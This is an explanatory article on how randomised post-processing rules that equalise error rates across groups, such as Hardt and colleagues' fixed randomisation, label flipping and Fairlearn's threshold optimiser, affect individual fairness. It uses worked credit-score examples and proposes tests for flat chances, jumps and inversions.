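# Randomised classifiers and group fairness: what fixed randomisation costs people with higher scores

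## Scores, error rates and two ideas of fairness

A randomised classifier is a decision rule that gives some people a probability of a yes and settles the outcome by a random draw. Researchers in algorithmic fairness use such rules to make an automated system err equally often in every group, for instance among black and white loan applicants. The technique took its current form in 2016, and *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) still describes it as a standard tool.

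Using randomisation to equalise error rates between groups can give individuals with very different risks the same chance of a loan. *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds* (Small, Sokol and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from American credit data. A white applicant with a credit score of 25 and another with 49.5 both get a 50% chance of a loan, although the one with 25 is 6.6 times more likely to default. The rule gives them the same chance because this helps to equalise error rates between white applicants and other groups. The lender may then, by chance, approve the applicant with 25 and refuse the one with 49.5.

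Equal error rates are a standard of fairness for groups, but the complaint from the applicant who scored 49.5 is about fairness to individuals. By that standard, people in similar positions should get similar treatment, and a better position should never count against anyone.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A score is a number that a model gives each person, and a higher score should signal a better prospect. Risk tools work the other way. A high score from COMPAS, a commercial program used by courts in several US states, signals a higher risk that a defendant will reoffend. A threshold turns scores into decisions. For example, a lender approves everyone whose score is at or above the threshold and refuses everyone else.

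Such a rule makes two kinds of mistake, so describing it requires two rates. The true positive rate is the lender's approval rate among people who would repay, and the false positive rate is its approval rate among people who would default. The table shows both for an invented group of 200 applicants, half of whom would repay.

| Score | Would repay | Would default | True positive rate with the threshold here | False positive rate with the threshold here |
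|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 40 | 100% | 100% |
| 40 | 20 | 30 | 90% | 60% |
| 60 | 30 | 20 | 70% | 30% |
| 80 | 40 | 10 | 40% | 10% |

With the threshold at 60, the lender approves 70 of the 100 people who would repay and 30 of the 100 who would default. Raising it to 80 avoids 30 − 10 = 20 bad loans but turns away 70 − 40 = 30 more good borrowers. Moving the threshold in either direction lowers one error rate and raises the other.

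The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots that trade-off, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. It runs from the bottom left corner, where the lender approves nobody, to the top right, where the lender approves everybody. A score that carries no information gives a straight diagonal line. The better the score, the further the curve bulges towards the top left corner, where the lender would approve every good borrower and no bad one.

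Each group has its own curve. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, drew one each for Asian, black, Hispanic and white people from a sample of 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. The score sorted white people most accurately. A lower curve is evidence that the score predicts less well for that group, not that the group defaults more often.

Both rates depend on whether the people a lender refused would have repaid, which the lender cannot observe directly. Researchers can estimate this from how people handle their other debts. Hardt and colleagues counted people as defaulters if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. In *How Costly is Noise?*, a study of US mortgages, Blattner and Nelson (2021) looked at how rejected applicants handled their other loans, such as car loans.

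### Equal error rates across groups

Write A for a person's group, Y = 1 for someone who would repay and Y = 0 for someone who would default, and Ŷ = 1 for an approval. Hardt and colleagues define equalised odds as the requirement that, for any two groups a and b,

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = b, Y = y), for both y = 1 and y = 0.

The equation requires groups to have equal true positive rates (y = 1) and equal false positive rates (y = 0). Equal opportunity is weaker and requires only equal true positive rates.

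Suppose the lender in the table also serves a second group, again with 100 people who would repay and 100 who would default. In this group, a threshold of 60 approves 60 of the good borrowers and 40 of the bad ones. The lender then violates both equal opportunity and equalised odds, because it approves 70% of good borrowers and 30% of bad ones in the first group, but 60% and 40% in the second. If it approved 70 good borrowers and 50 bad ones in the second group, it would satisfy equal opportunity but still violate equalised odds, because 50% of the people who would default would get loans, compared with 30% in the first group.

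One argument for these requirements is that a lender may refuse people who would have repaid, and may do so more often in some groups than in others. When Hardt and colleagues applied a single threshold to everyone in the 2003 data, black people who would not have defaulted were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people who would not have defaulted. Demographic parity, an older remedy, requires the lender to approve the same share of each group. A lender can meet it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in another. It also rules out a perfect predictor when default rates differ between groups, whereas equalised odds always permits one.

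Hardt and colleagues also argue that equalised odds gives lenders a reason to improve their scores. A lender that only maximises profit has little reason to work out who the good borrowers are in a small group that its score describes badly, and those borrowers lose out. Under equalised odds, the group that the score describes worst limits how well the lender can do in every group. This shifts the burden of a poor score to the lender, which, unlike applicants, can buy better data.

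That feature is also the main objection, because until the score improves, the lender has to sort everyone as badly as it sorts the most difficult group. *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) describes a classifier that errs more often in group A than in group B, and a correction that decides some of group B's cases at random until the error rates match. Nothing changes for group A, and group B is worse off, so neither group has a reason to prefer the correction. The incentive argument answers this objection only if lenders respond by improving their scores, and the 2003 credit data cannot test whether they would.

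There are other criteria for group fairness besides equalised odds. In 2016 critics of COMPAS pointed out that its false positive rate was higher for black defendants. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that the proper test was whether a given label was correct equally often in each group, and that COMPAS passed. Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022), in *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, explain that the main group criteria are incompatible with one another except in special cases that seldom occur in practice. Anyone who adopts equalised odds therefore usually gives up another kind of equality between groups.

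### Similar people, similar chances

None of this constrains how the lender treats two members of the same group. For that, the usual starting point is individual fairness, which Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, formulated for randomised classifiers. Their rule M assigns each person x a probability distribution over outcomes, M(x). It is fair if, for every two people x and y,

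D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where d measures how different the two people are for the task at hand and D measures how different their distributions are. For a yes-or-no decision, under the simplest choice of D, the left side is just the gap between their chances of approval.

If similarity is measured by closeness in score, the condition becomes |p(r) − p(s)| ≤ L × |r − s|, where p(r) is the chance of approval at score r. This is called a Lipschitz condition, and the smallest L that satisfies it is the Lipschitz constant, the largest change in the chance of approval per point of score. With L = 0.02, the chances of approval for two applicants one point apart can differ by at most two percentage points, and those for applicants who score 25 and 49.5 by at most 49 percentage points.

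If the chance of a loan jumps at some score, no finite constant L is large enough. In an example from Small and colleagues, an applicant with a score of 24.5 has no chance of a loan, while one with 25 has a 50% chance. If the jump is exactly at 25, applicants with 24.9 and 24.99 also have no chance, so the same gap of 50 percentage points occurs over ever smaller differences in score. An ordinary threshold has the same problem, because the chance jumps from 0 to 100%.

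Zuo and Khalili (2026), in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, prove a version of this for settings in which people can raise their own scores at a cost. Any single fixed threshold violates the condition, provided that changes in people's features actually change their scores. This is because a rule without randomness has to switch abruptly between rejection and approval at some point, unless it treats everyone alike. A randomly drawn threshold can satisfy the condition, as long as no narrow range of thresholds is too likely to be drawn, because the chance of approval then rises gradually with the score. Randomness therefore does not in itself conflict with individual fairness.

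The condition limits how fast chances may change, but not in which direction. Dwork and colleagues observe that giving everyone the same chance satisfies it, so they look for the rule that minimises the decision maker's loss among those that meet the condition. Preserving the order of the scores takes a separate constraint. Under a score-monotone rule, a higher score never lowers the chance of approval within a group, and the rule is strict where a higher score raises that chance. The closest earlier statement is in *Fairness in Learning* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2016), where an algorithm may choose one applicant with a higher probability than another only if the first has the higher expected quality. That requirement concerns applicants' real expected quality and applies across groups, whereas score monotonicity concerns scores within one group.

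The rule in the loan example is score-monotone, because the chance of a loan goes from 0 to 50% to 100% as the score rises and a lower score never gets a better chance. The applicant with 49.5 can still object that the rule is not strictly monotone, since 24.5 additional points did not raise their chance, or that the chance jumps at the cutoffs.

One reason to compare people only within groups is that equalising rates usually means treating the same score differently in different groups. Two people with identical scores then get different chances even though the distance between them is zero, so the Lipschitz condition fails for every L. Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, make this argument about demographic parity and describe the tension as more general. Small and colleagues avoid the tension by assuming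 that people in different groups are too different to count as similar. Someone who thinks that race has no bearing on how similar two borrowers are will reject that assumption. The applicant with a score of 49.5 still has a complaint either way, because both applicants in the example are white.

### Before the draw and after it

Both requirements on individuals concern the probability of getting a loan, but each applicant ends up either with a loan or without one. In *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty*, Singh, Kempe and Joachims (2021) consider two equally good candidates for one position. Choosing between them with a coin flip is fair ex ante (before the flip), because both have the same probability of selection, but unfair ex post (after it), because only one of them gets the position. If the same two people competed many times, each would be chosen about half the time, but a single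 mortgage application offers no such repetition.

An inversion is an outcome in which the lender approves someone with a lower score and refuses someone with a higher score in the same group. If the lender makes a separate, independent draw for each applicant, the probability of an inversion between two of them is

(chance of the lower-scored person) × (1 − chance of the higher-scored person).

For the applicants with scores of 25 and 49.5, the probability of an inversion, in which the lower-scored person is approved and the higher-scored person is refused, is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. If a strict rule gave them approval chances of 20% and 80% instead, the chances would follow the scores, but an inversion would still happen with probability 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. With independent draws, an inversion is impossible only if the lower-scored person has no chance of approval or the higher-scored person is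 certain of it.

A definition of fairness therefore has to specify whether it applies to chances before the draw or outcomes after it. Baumann and colleagues' definition of within-group fairness applies to outcomes and requires that, in each group, everyone approved has a higher probability of success than everyone refused. They also describe the idea as a higher chance of approval for people with a higher probability of success. The two descriptions are nearly equivalent for a rule without random draws, but not for the rule with chances of 20% and 80%. That rule always keeps the chances of approval in the same order as the probabilities of success, but it violates the outcome definition whenever an inversion occurs.

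### How much a higher score proves

An inversion is less troubling when the score is less informative. Singh and colleagues treat grades, ratings and test results as noisy signals of unobserved merit. Of two job applicants with grade averages of 3.9 and 3.8, the first is slightly more likely to be the better candidate, but they think always choosing the first would be highly unfair to the second. They propose that if there is a probability ρ that A's merit matches or exceeds B's, a fair policy must give A a result no worse than B's with a probability of ρ or more. On this view, an inversion between close scores may not be unjust. The argument favours chances that increase with the strength of the evidence, so it gives little support to equal chances at scores of 25 and 49.5, where default risk differs greatly.

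The amount of noise also varies between groups. Blattner and Nelson studied VantageScore 3.0, a widely used US credit score, and found that its accuracy, measured by the area under the ROC curve, was 7% to 9% lower for minority or low-income mortgage applicants. In their model of the mortgage market, the standard deviation of the noise was 2.2 times as high for minority applicants as for others. Training a separate model for each group hardly narrowed the gap, because much of the problem was in the data, such as credit files with few loans or a short history. A ten-point difference in score is therefore weaker evidence about some applicants than about others, and better modelling cannot easily fix this.

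A score can also consistently overstate or understate some people's prospects. Hardt and colleagues warn that the recorded outcome may itself be unreliable or biased, and that credit scores use features, such as the number of bank accounts a person keeps, that may vary with culture and hence with race. Checking error rates will not always expose the problem. Hardt and colleagues construct two situations that no test can tell apart using only data on scores, groups and outcomes. In one, the most accurate score uses group membership itself as evidence, while in the other it uses only a feature such as wealth, which directly affects repayment and happens to differ between groups. A score-monotone rule does not correct a faulty score either. If the score understates some people's prospects, the rule carries that error into their chances of approval.

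## Equalising error rates by deciding some cases at random

Hardt and colleagues leave the score as it is and change only how the lender turns it into decisions, an approach known as post-processing. The lender needs past data on scores, groups and repayment to design the rule, and only an applicant's score and group to apply it. The method is easy to adopt because nobody has to retrain the model or look inside it. But the lender must use each applicant's group when making the decision. Fairlearn's developers warn in the user guide for *Threshold optimizer*, their open-source implementation of the method, that this could amount to disparate treatment under US anti-discrimination law or direct discrimination under EU law.

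### From several curves to one point

The lender draws an ROC curve for each group. A single threshold gives one point on the curve. By choosing at random between two thresholds, the lender can reach any point on the straight line between them. For example, if it applies a strict threshold to a random half of the applicants and a lenient one to the other half, its true positive and false positive rates are both midway between those of the two thresholds. Randomising in this way lets the lender reach any point between the curve and the diagonal. Where the curve dips below the straight line between two of its points, mixing those two thresholds also does better than using any single threshold between them.

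Next, the lender looks for points that it can reach in every group, which are the points on or under all the curves. The best of them lie along the upper edge of this shared area. At each false positive rate, the edge follows whichever group's curve is lowest there. The lender then picks the point on the edge that minimises

c₁ × (false positive rate) + c₂ × (1 − true positive rate),

where c₁ and c₂ are the weights that it puts on making a bad loan and on refusing a good borrower. In their study of American credit scores, Hardt and colleagues assume a lender that breaks even when 82% of its borrowers repay. A bad loan then costs 82/18, or about 4.6 times, as much as a missed good one.

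Finally, the lender sets a rule in each group that produces the chosen pair of rates. One threshold is enough in a group whose curve passes through the chosen point. In a group whose curve runs above that point, the lender has to do worse than the score allows, so it chooses at random between two thresholds.

### Why one threshold per group is not enough

Equalised odds requires two rates to match across groups, but a lender that doesn't randomise can set only one threshold for each group. It can therefore match both rates only where the groups' ROC curves meet. All ROC curves meet at the two corners, where the lender approves nobody or everybody, but neither policy is useful. If the score predicts better in one group at every threshold, the curves meet nowhere else. Even if they do cross elsewhere, the lender might make far too many bad loans or turn away most of its good borrowers at that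 point.

Adding groups makes this harder. With three groups, the lender can set three thresholds but must satisfy four equations. With the four racial groups in the 2003 credit data, it has four thresholds and six equations. To satisfy them all, every group's curve would have to pass through the same point, which would be a coincidence.

The lender does not have to randomise if the two groups' scores differ only in level. Hardt and colleagues construct a score that is equally informative in both groups but higher in one by a fixed amount. The two ROC curves then coincide, so the lender can satisfy equalised odds by shifting one group's threshold by that amount. If the score predicts better for one group than for the other, the lender usually does have to randomise. Equal opportunity avoids the need to randomise because it requires only one rate to match.

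### The random band

To reach a point under a group's curve, the lender picks a lower threshold t₁ and an upper threshold t₂ so that the straight line between their points on the curve passes through the target. It also picks a probability p. The chance of approval at score s is then

- 0 if s is below t₁,
- p if s is at least t₁ but below t₂,
- 1 if s is t₂ or higher.

This is the same as drawing a threshold at random, with probability p for t₁ and 1 − p for t₂. Applicants who score t₂ or more pass either way, and applicants below t₁ fail either way. Those in between pass only if the draw gives t₁. The group's true positive rate is therefore

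p × (true positive rate at t₁) + (1 − p) × (true positive rate at t₂),

and its false positive rate follows the same formula. The value of p depends on how far along the line the target lies.

Small and colleagues call this fixed randomisation, because p is the same throughout the random band. Each group can have its own band and its own p. In their credit example, p is 50% for white applicants and 97.2% for black applicants.

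More than one band would work, because many straight lines pass through a point under a curve and each line gives a different pair of thresholds. For the credit data, Hardt and colleagues chose the band that contained the fewest people. That is sensible, but equalised odds does not require it.

Training a model to be fair from the start would not avoid the drawbacks of randomisation if the lender already has an ideal score, meaning the true probability of repayment given everything the lender knows about the applicant. Hardt and colleagues prove that no rule that uses the same information and satisfies equalised odds can have a lower expected loss than the best such rule based on the ideal score and group alone. With an imperfect score, the best such rule's expected loss exceeds the optimum by at most 2√2 × d, if the loss from any single mistake is at most 1. Here d is the largest difference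 between the imperfect and ideal scores in the share of people above any threshold, among repayers or defaulters in any group. When the score is already close to ideal, retraining on the same data can gain very little, and only new information about applicants would help much.

### A worked example

Suppose group A consists of 500 people who would repay and 500 who would default, and the score sorts them into five bands.

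| Score band | Repayers | Defaulters | Share who would repay | True positive rate with the threshold here | False positive rate with the threshold here |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 225 | 25 | 90% | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 125 | 50 | 71% | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 60 | 75 | 44% | 0.82 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 40 | 100 | 29% | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 50 | 250 | 17% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The score predicts less well in group B. At a false positive rate of 0.20, the highest true positive rate the lender can reach for that group is 0.60, and the lender chooses these two rates for both groups.

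No single threshold in group A gives those rates. A threshold at band 4 does better on both counts, with a true positive rate of 0.70 and a false positive rate of 0.15. The lender therefore mixes a threshold at band 5 with one at band 2. The line between them runs from a false positive rate of 0.05 to 0.50 and from a true positive rate of 0.45 to 0.90, and the target lies one third of the way along. So p = 1/3. The lender always approves band 5, approves bands 2 to 4 with a chance of 1/3, and never approves band 1. On average it approves

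- 225 + (125 + 60 + 40)/3 = 300 of the 500 repayers, a true positive rate of 0.60,
- 25 + (50 + 75 + 100)/3 = 100 of the 500 defaulters, a false positive rate of 0.20.

If the lender can place thresholds only between whole bands, no other pair reaches this point. As a result, applicants in band 4, of whom 71% would repay, have the same chance of a loan as applicants in band 2, of whom 29% would.

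### Levelling down

Without the fairness requirement, the lender could have kept the threshold at band 4 in group A. It would then have approved 350 repayers and refused 425 defaulters, so 77.5% of its decisions would have been right. Under the fixed rule, it approves 300 repayers and refuses 400 defaulters, so 70% of its decisions are right. It makes 50 fewer good loans and 25 more bad ones. On average, repayers in band 4 receive about 83 fewer loans in total, while those in bands 2 and 3 receive about 33 more.

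Nothing changes for group B, whose threshold stays the same. Philosophers call this levelling down, because it achieves equality by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other. The correction in *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* does the same, and Fairlearn's developers acknowledge in their user guide that randomised thresholds have this effect.

Group B may still gain from the wider change of policy. If the lender previously applied one threshold to everybody, its move to equalised odds might include a lower threshold for group B, so more of that group's good borrowers would get loans. But the lender could lower that threshold without deciding any of group A's cases at random.

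Hardt and colleagues see this loss as an incentive for lenders to improve their scores, and add that the incentive does not shrink with the size of the group. Suppose group B has only 200 applicants, half of whom would repay, and that better data would let the lender reach the same error rates there as a threshold at band 4 gives in group A. The lender would make 15 fewer mistakes in group B and could stop randomising in group A, which would avoid another 75. Without the fairness requirement, the same data would avoid only the 15 mistakes in group B, so the requirement makes the improvement six times as valuable.

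Hardt and colleagues calculate from credit data that a lender would earn 99.3% of the highest possible profit with a single threshold for everyone, 92.8% under equal opportunity, 80.2% under equalised odds and 69.8% under demographic parity. The lender loses more than twice as much profit under equalised odds as under equal opportunity, which still lets it use the score's better accuracy among white people. These percentages depend on counting a default on any of a person's accounts, which happens to 18% of people at the usual cut-off for prime loans. The risk of default on an individual new loan is only about 2%. Hardt and colleagues used the broader measure because it shows the difference between the two criteria more clearly.

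Borrowers also bear some of the burden. Hardt and colleagues find that equalised odds makes lending more conservative, so good borrowers in every group have a slightly harder time getting loans. In the worked example, 50 people in group A who would repay go without loans immediately, while a better score may come later or not at all. Hardt and colleagues also advise lenders to use post-processing only when they can no longer get better features or more data. This advice is in tension with their argument about incentives, because a lender that cannot improve its score cannot respond to the pressure to do so.

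### Flipping yes-or-no labels

Sometimes the lender has only a yes or no from an existing model, not a score. Hardt and colleagues give a version for this case, in which the lender sometimes overrides the model's answer at random. With two groups, the lender chooses four probabilities: the chance of approval after a yes and after a no, in each group. The expected loss and the conditions for equalised odds are linear in these probabilities, so a linear program finds the best solution. In each group, the achievable pairs of true and false positive rates form a parallelogram whose corners correspond to refusing everyone, approving everyone, following the model's answer and reversing it.

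*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* contains a formula for the two chances in a group once the target is known. Write T and F for the target true and false positive rates, m for the share of repayers whose label is no, and d for the share of defaulters whose label is no. Then

chance after a no = [F(1 − m) − T(1 − d)] / (d − m),

chance after a yes = (Td − Fm) / (d − m).

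Suppose the label in group A is yes for bands 4 and 5 and no for the rest, so m = 0.30 and d = 0.85. To reach the target of 0.60 and 0.20, the lender approves each person with a yes with probability 9/11 (82%) and each person with a no with probability 1/11 (9%).

This version makes the decision partly random for everyone in the group. An applicant in band 5, who is always approved under fixed randomisation, now has an 18% chance of refusal, while someone in band 1 has a 9% chance of a loan. For applicants in band 4, the chance of a loan rises from 33% to 82%.

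Discarding the score can also reduce the share of repayers the lender can approve at a given false positive rate. At a rate of 5% in group A, the lender can approve 45% of repayers with a threshold at band 5, but only 23% by randomising on the label alone.

AIF360, an open-source fairness toolkit that IBM first released, includes this label-flipping method under the name of equalised odds post-processing.

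### Replacing scores with the group average

A different method requires scores to be calibrated, so that, for instance, 60% of the people with a score of 60% go on to repay. Earlier research had proved that calibrated scores cannot also satisfy equalised odds when groups repay at different rates, unless prediction is perfect. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) therefore keeps the scores calibrated and equalises only one error rate, or one weighted sum of the two error rates.

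They measure errors in the scores themselves, before anyone applies a threshold. Their version of the false negative rate is the average of 1 − score among people who would repay. To raise this error in the better-predicted group, they discard the scores of randomly chosen members and substitute the group's average rate of repayment. The share of members whose scores they discard is

α = (error in the worse-predicted group − error in the better-predicted group) / (error if everyone had the average − error in the better-predicted group).

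In group A of the worked example, each band's calibrated score is the share of people in that band who would repay. With these scores the error is 0.32, and it would be 0.50 if everyone had the group's average score of 50%. If the error in group B were 0.40, matching it would require an α of about 0.43, so about 43% of group A, chosen without regard to their scores, would get a score of 50%. The scores stay calibrated because a random sample of the group repays at the group's average rate.

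The lender's threshold determines who loses from this. If the lender approves scores of 60% or more, people in bands 4 and 5 whose scores it discards do not get a loan. If the threshold is 50%, those people still get their loans, and so does anyone in bands 1 to 3 whose score it discards.

Pleiss and colleagues are themselves dissatisfied with the method, because it equalises errors only by making predictions worse for one group, and it harms a random subset of that group. They expect most practitioners to object, especially in health care or criminal justice. They also prove that no other method can keep the scores calibrated and equalise the chosen error with fewer mistakes, though another might spread the harm more evenly.

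Their experiments gave mixed results. On heart disease data, equalising a weighted sum of errors between middle-aged and older adults required little change. On income data, equalising false negative rates between women and men widened the gap in false positive rates. On COMPAS data, the method could not equalise false positive rates between black and white defendants. Even giving every white defendant the group's average score would not have raised their false positive rate enough.

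AIF360 also offers this method. Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025) examined version 0.6.1 in *BiMi Sheets*, a set of information sheets on software for reducing bias. They note that the method comes with no guarantee of fairness and did not seem to improve fairness on a standard dataset of census incomes.

### Ignoring the score some of the time

Fairlearn uses two kinds of randomisation, depending on the criterion. When only one rate has to match, it mixes two thresholds. In an example from the user guide, a model predicts whether diabetic patients will be readmitted to hospital, and the true positive rates for women and men must be equal. A woman with a score above 0.110 is always predicted to be readmitted, and one with a score between 0.096 and 0.110 has a 37% chance of that prediction. Even this weaker requirement calls for randomness because real data contain a finite number of scores.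 Each group's ROC curve therefore moves in steps, and the two groups' steps rarely line up exactly.

For equalised odds, the tool adds a further random element. With probability q it ignores the score altogether and tosses a biased coin that comes up yes with probability c. Otherwise it applies the mixture of two thresholds. The chance of a yes at score s is

q × c + (1 − q) × (chance under the mixture at s).

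This lowers the group's point from its curve towards the diagonal. In the hospital example with racial groups, c is 0.511 for everyone, while q varies. It is highest, at 0.445, for Asian patients, whose curve lies above all the others, so the tool ignores the score most often in the group where the score works best. Asian patients with the highest scores are predicted to be readmitted only 78% of the time, and those with the lowest scores still get that prediction 23% of the time. For white patients, q is only 0.071, and the corresponding figures are over 96% and about 4%.

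According to Fairlearn's reference documentation, version 0.13.0 introduced a tolerance that lets users accept a small remaining gap between groups, but the tolerance does not work with equalised odds. Before version 0.10, the tool by default used a classifier's yes-or-no predictions instead of its scores, which left only two possible chances of a positive decision in each group, as in label flipping. The tool now uses scores by default where the model provides them.

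Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, give the general form of this approach, which mixes a threshold rule, or a mixture of two threshold rules, with a random classifier that approves everyone with the same probability. The lender can choose the starting rule, the weight on the random classifier and its probability of approval. They show that this is equivalent to flipping labels at random. In group A, for instance, the lender could start from the threshold at band 4 and, in 3/11 of cases, ignore the result and approve with probability 1/3. The chance of approval is then 9/11 for people who pass the threshold and 1/11 for those who don't, as before.

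Jiang and Dobriban use the method to bring groups close together on four criteria at once: approval rates, true positive rates, false positive rates and the share of approvals that turn out to be correct. On COMPAS data, accuracy fell from 68% to 61%, compared with 62% for the best rule that met the criteria on the test data. On a larger income dataset, it fell from 79% to 69%, which matched the best possible result. The random step changed only about 6% of the initial threshold rule's decisions in the first case and 3% in the second. But they acknowledge that this step can affect anyone, and suggest that future methods might confine the randomness to part of the population.

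### The same error rates, different people at risk

The next table gives the chance of approval in group A under each rule that reaches the target of 0.60 and 0.20, and under the threshold the lender would have chosen for that group alone. The last column applies Fairlearn's formula, with q = 7/27 and c = 0.20.

| Score band | Share who would repay | Threshold at band 4 | Fixed randomisation | Label flipping, or mixing with a random classifier | Fairlearn's formula |
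|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 100% | 100% | 82% | 79% |
| 4 | 71% | 100% | 33% | 82% | 79% |
| 3 | 44% | 0% | 33% | 9% | 30% |
| 2 | 29% | 0% | 33% | 9% | 5% |
| 1 | 17% | 0% | 0% | 9% | 5% |

Fixed randomisation protects band 5 and puts the heaviest loss on band 4. The other rules spread the risk of refusal over both bands and give even the lowest scorers some chance of a loan. Fixed randomisation subjects 450 of the 1,000 people in the group to a draw, while the other rules subject all 1,000. Yet on average it reverses about 208 of the decisions the lender would have made with its threshold at band 4, compared with 130 for label flipping and 151 for Fairlearn's formula. The choice of rule therefore depends on whether the lender would rather keep most people out of the draw or overturn as few decisions as possible.

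*Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* also objects that randomisation falls on people who are unlucky rather than on those whose cases are the most uncertain. This objection is strongest against rules that can refuse someone in band 5, where the lender has little doubt. Fixed randomisation avoids this by randomising only in the middle of the range, but it wrongly treats bands 2 and 4 as equally uncertain.

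The rules can vary in these ways because equalised odds fixes only how many repayers and how many defaulters the lender approves in group A. The lender sets five approval probabilities, one for each band, and many combinations give the same two totals. An auditor who checks only the error rates cannot tell these rules apart.

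## Measuring what people with higher scores lose

An auditor needs to know the chance of approval at each score, as well as the error rates, to find out what a random rule does to individuals. Four tests cover the main complaints. They check whether people with very different prospects get the same chance, whether people with nearly the same prospects get very different chances, whether someone with a lower score can get a loan when someone with a higher score doesn't, and whether members of one group get a chance of approval that nobody in another group can have.

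### Four tests

Here p(s) is the chance of approval at score s, and π(s) is the share of people with that score who would succeed, for example by repaying.

The test for flat chances looks at all the scores that carry the same chance of approval and measures how much their success rates differ:

highest π(s) − lowest π(s), among scores with the same p(s).

If the result is zero, people with the same chance also have the same prospects. A single unusual score can distort this figure, so it helps to also calculate the standard deviation of π(s), weighting each score by the number of people who have it.

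The test for jumps compares the chance of approval at a threshold t with the chance just below it:

jump at t = p(t) − p(just below t).

Small and colleagues show that under fixed randomisation, the jump is p at the lower edge of the random band and 1 − p at the upper edge. The two add up to 100 percentage points, so at least one is 50 or more. An ordinary threshold has a single jump of 100 points, so fixed randomisation usually does better on this test. But it creates two places, instead of one, where a tiny error in the score matters a great deal.

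The test for inversions uses the earlier formula for the probability that, of two people in the same group, only the lower-scored one gets a loan. For two people in the random band, with a separate draw for each, it comes to

p(1 − p).

This figure is highest when p is one half, at 25%, and falls towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1. The complaint can still be strong when the figure is low. If the lender refuses the higher-scored person, the probability that it approves any given lower-scored person in the band is p. When p is 97%, few pairs are inverted, but someone who loses the draw can assume that nearly everyone below them in the band got a loan.

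The remaining test compares groups. Small and colleagues call it equalised individual odds, and it requires every chance of approval that exists in one group to exist at some score in every other group:

{all values of p(s) in group a} = {all values of p(s) in group b}, for any two groups a and b.

Small and colleagues describe this as a relatively weak notion of fairness. It doesn't depend on how many people get each chance or what score they need to get it. It is also very strict in one respect, because chances of 50% and 50.1% count as different. If one group has a single threshold, as the group with the least accurate score usually does, each of its members has a chance of either 0% or 100%. Any random band in another group then violates the condition.

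Only the test for flat chances needs data on who succeeds. An outsider can work out the other three from the thresholds and probabilities alone.

### The five-band example

In group A of the earlier example, bands 2 and 4 have the same 1/3 chance of a loan, although their repayment rates differ by about 43 percentage points, which is the result for flat chances. The standard deviation of the repayment rate across all 450 people in the random range is 18 points. The chance of a loan jumps by 33 points between bands 1 and 2 and by 67 points between bands 4 and 5. For two people from different bands within the random range, the probability of an inversion is 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9, or 22%. The rule also fails equalised individual odds, because group B has a single threshold, so nobody there can have a 1/3 chance.

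The figure for a single pair understates how visible inversions would be. An applicant in band 4 who loses the draw has a higher score than 275 people in bands 2 and 3. The lender approves 92 of them on average and is practically certain to approve at least one.

With a threshold at band 4, the lender would have approved all 175 people in that band. It now refuses about 117 of them, including the 83 repayers already mentioned.

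The next table shows the results of three of the tests for this threshold and for the random rules from the previous section, which all produce the same error rates in group A. The last row gives the average number of inversions among the 389,525 pairs of group A applicants from different bands.

| | Threshold at band 4 | Fixed randomisation | Label flipping | Fairlearn's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
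| Largest gap in repayment rates among people with the same chance | 28 points | 43 points | 28 points | 19 points |
| Largest jump between neighbouring bands | 100 points | 67 points | 73 points | 49 points |
| Average number of inversions | 0 | 14,900 | 18,900 | 17,000 |

Of the three random rules, fixed randomisation produces the fewest inversions but does worst on flat chances. Fairlearn's formula does best on flat chances and jumps, partly because it divides applicants into three levels whose members have more similar prospects. It does this by making everyone's outcome partly random. Different data could change the ranking, but a lender that switches rules to address one complaint can easily make another worse.

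### Credit scores

Small and colleagues worked out fixed rules for the 2003 credit data, with separate thresholds for four racial groups. The table shows their thresholds and probabilities, and the results for jumps and inversions.

| Group | Random band | Chance of a loan in the band | Jump at the lower edge | Jump at the upper edge | Probability of an inversion within the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
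| White | 25 to 50 | 50% | 50 points | 50 points | 25% |
| Black | 23.5 to 85 | 97.2% | 97.2 points | 2.8 points | 2.7% |
| Asian | 35.5 to 49 | 72.8% | 72.8 points | 27.2 points | 19.8% |
| Hispanic | None (threshold at 30) | None | 100 points | None | 0% |

These rules perform very well by the usual standards. Small and colleagues measure a gap of 0.28 in equalised odds when each group's threshold is set to maximise accuracy in that group, where a gap of zero means that error rates match across groups. The fixed rules reduce the gap to less than 0.0001, and 81% to 83% of their decisions are correct in each of the three groups with a random band.

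Comparing white applicants with one another reveals the problems. The applicant with a score of 24.5 has no chance of a loan, despite being only 1.03 times as likely to default as the one with 25. The applicant with 49.5 has the same chance of a loan as the one with 25, despite being far less likely to default, and would be certain of approval with half a point more.

For black applicants, the rule is close to a single threshold at 23.5. The lender approves applicants above it, except for a random 2.8% of those scoring up to 85. As a result, about one in 36 black applicants with a score of 80 is refused a loan, while 97% of those with a score of 24 get one.

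Some of this loss may come from the choice of band rather than from fixed randomisation itself. Hardt and colleagues chose the band that contained the fewest people, whereas Small and colleagues leave minimising the number of people exposed to a draw for future work. A narrower band for black applicants would probably need a lower p. Narrowing the band would protect people with scores near 80 but make inversions more likely between any two people still in it.

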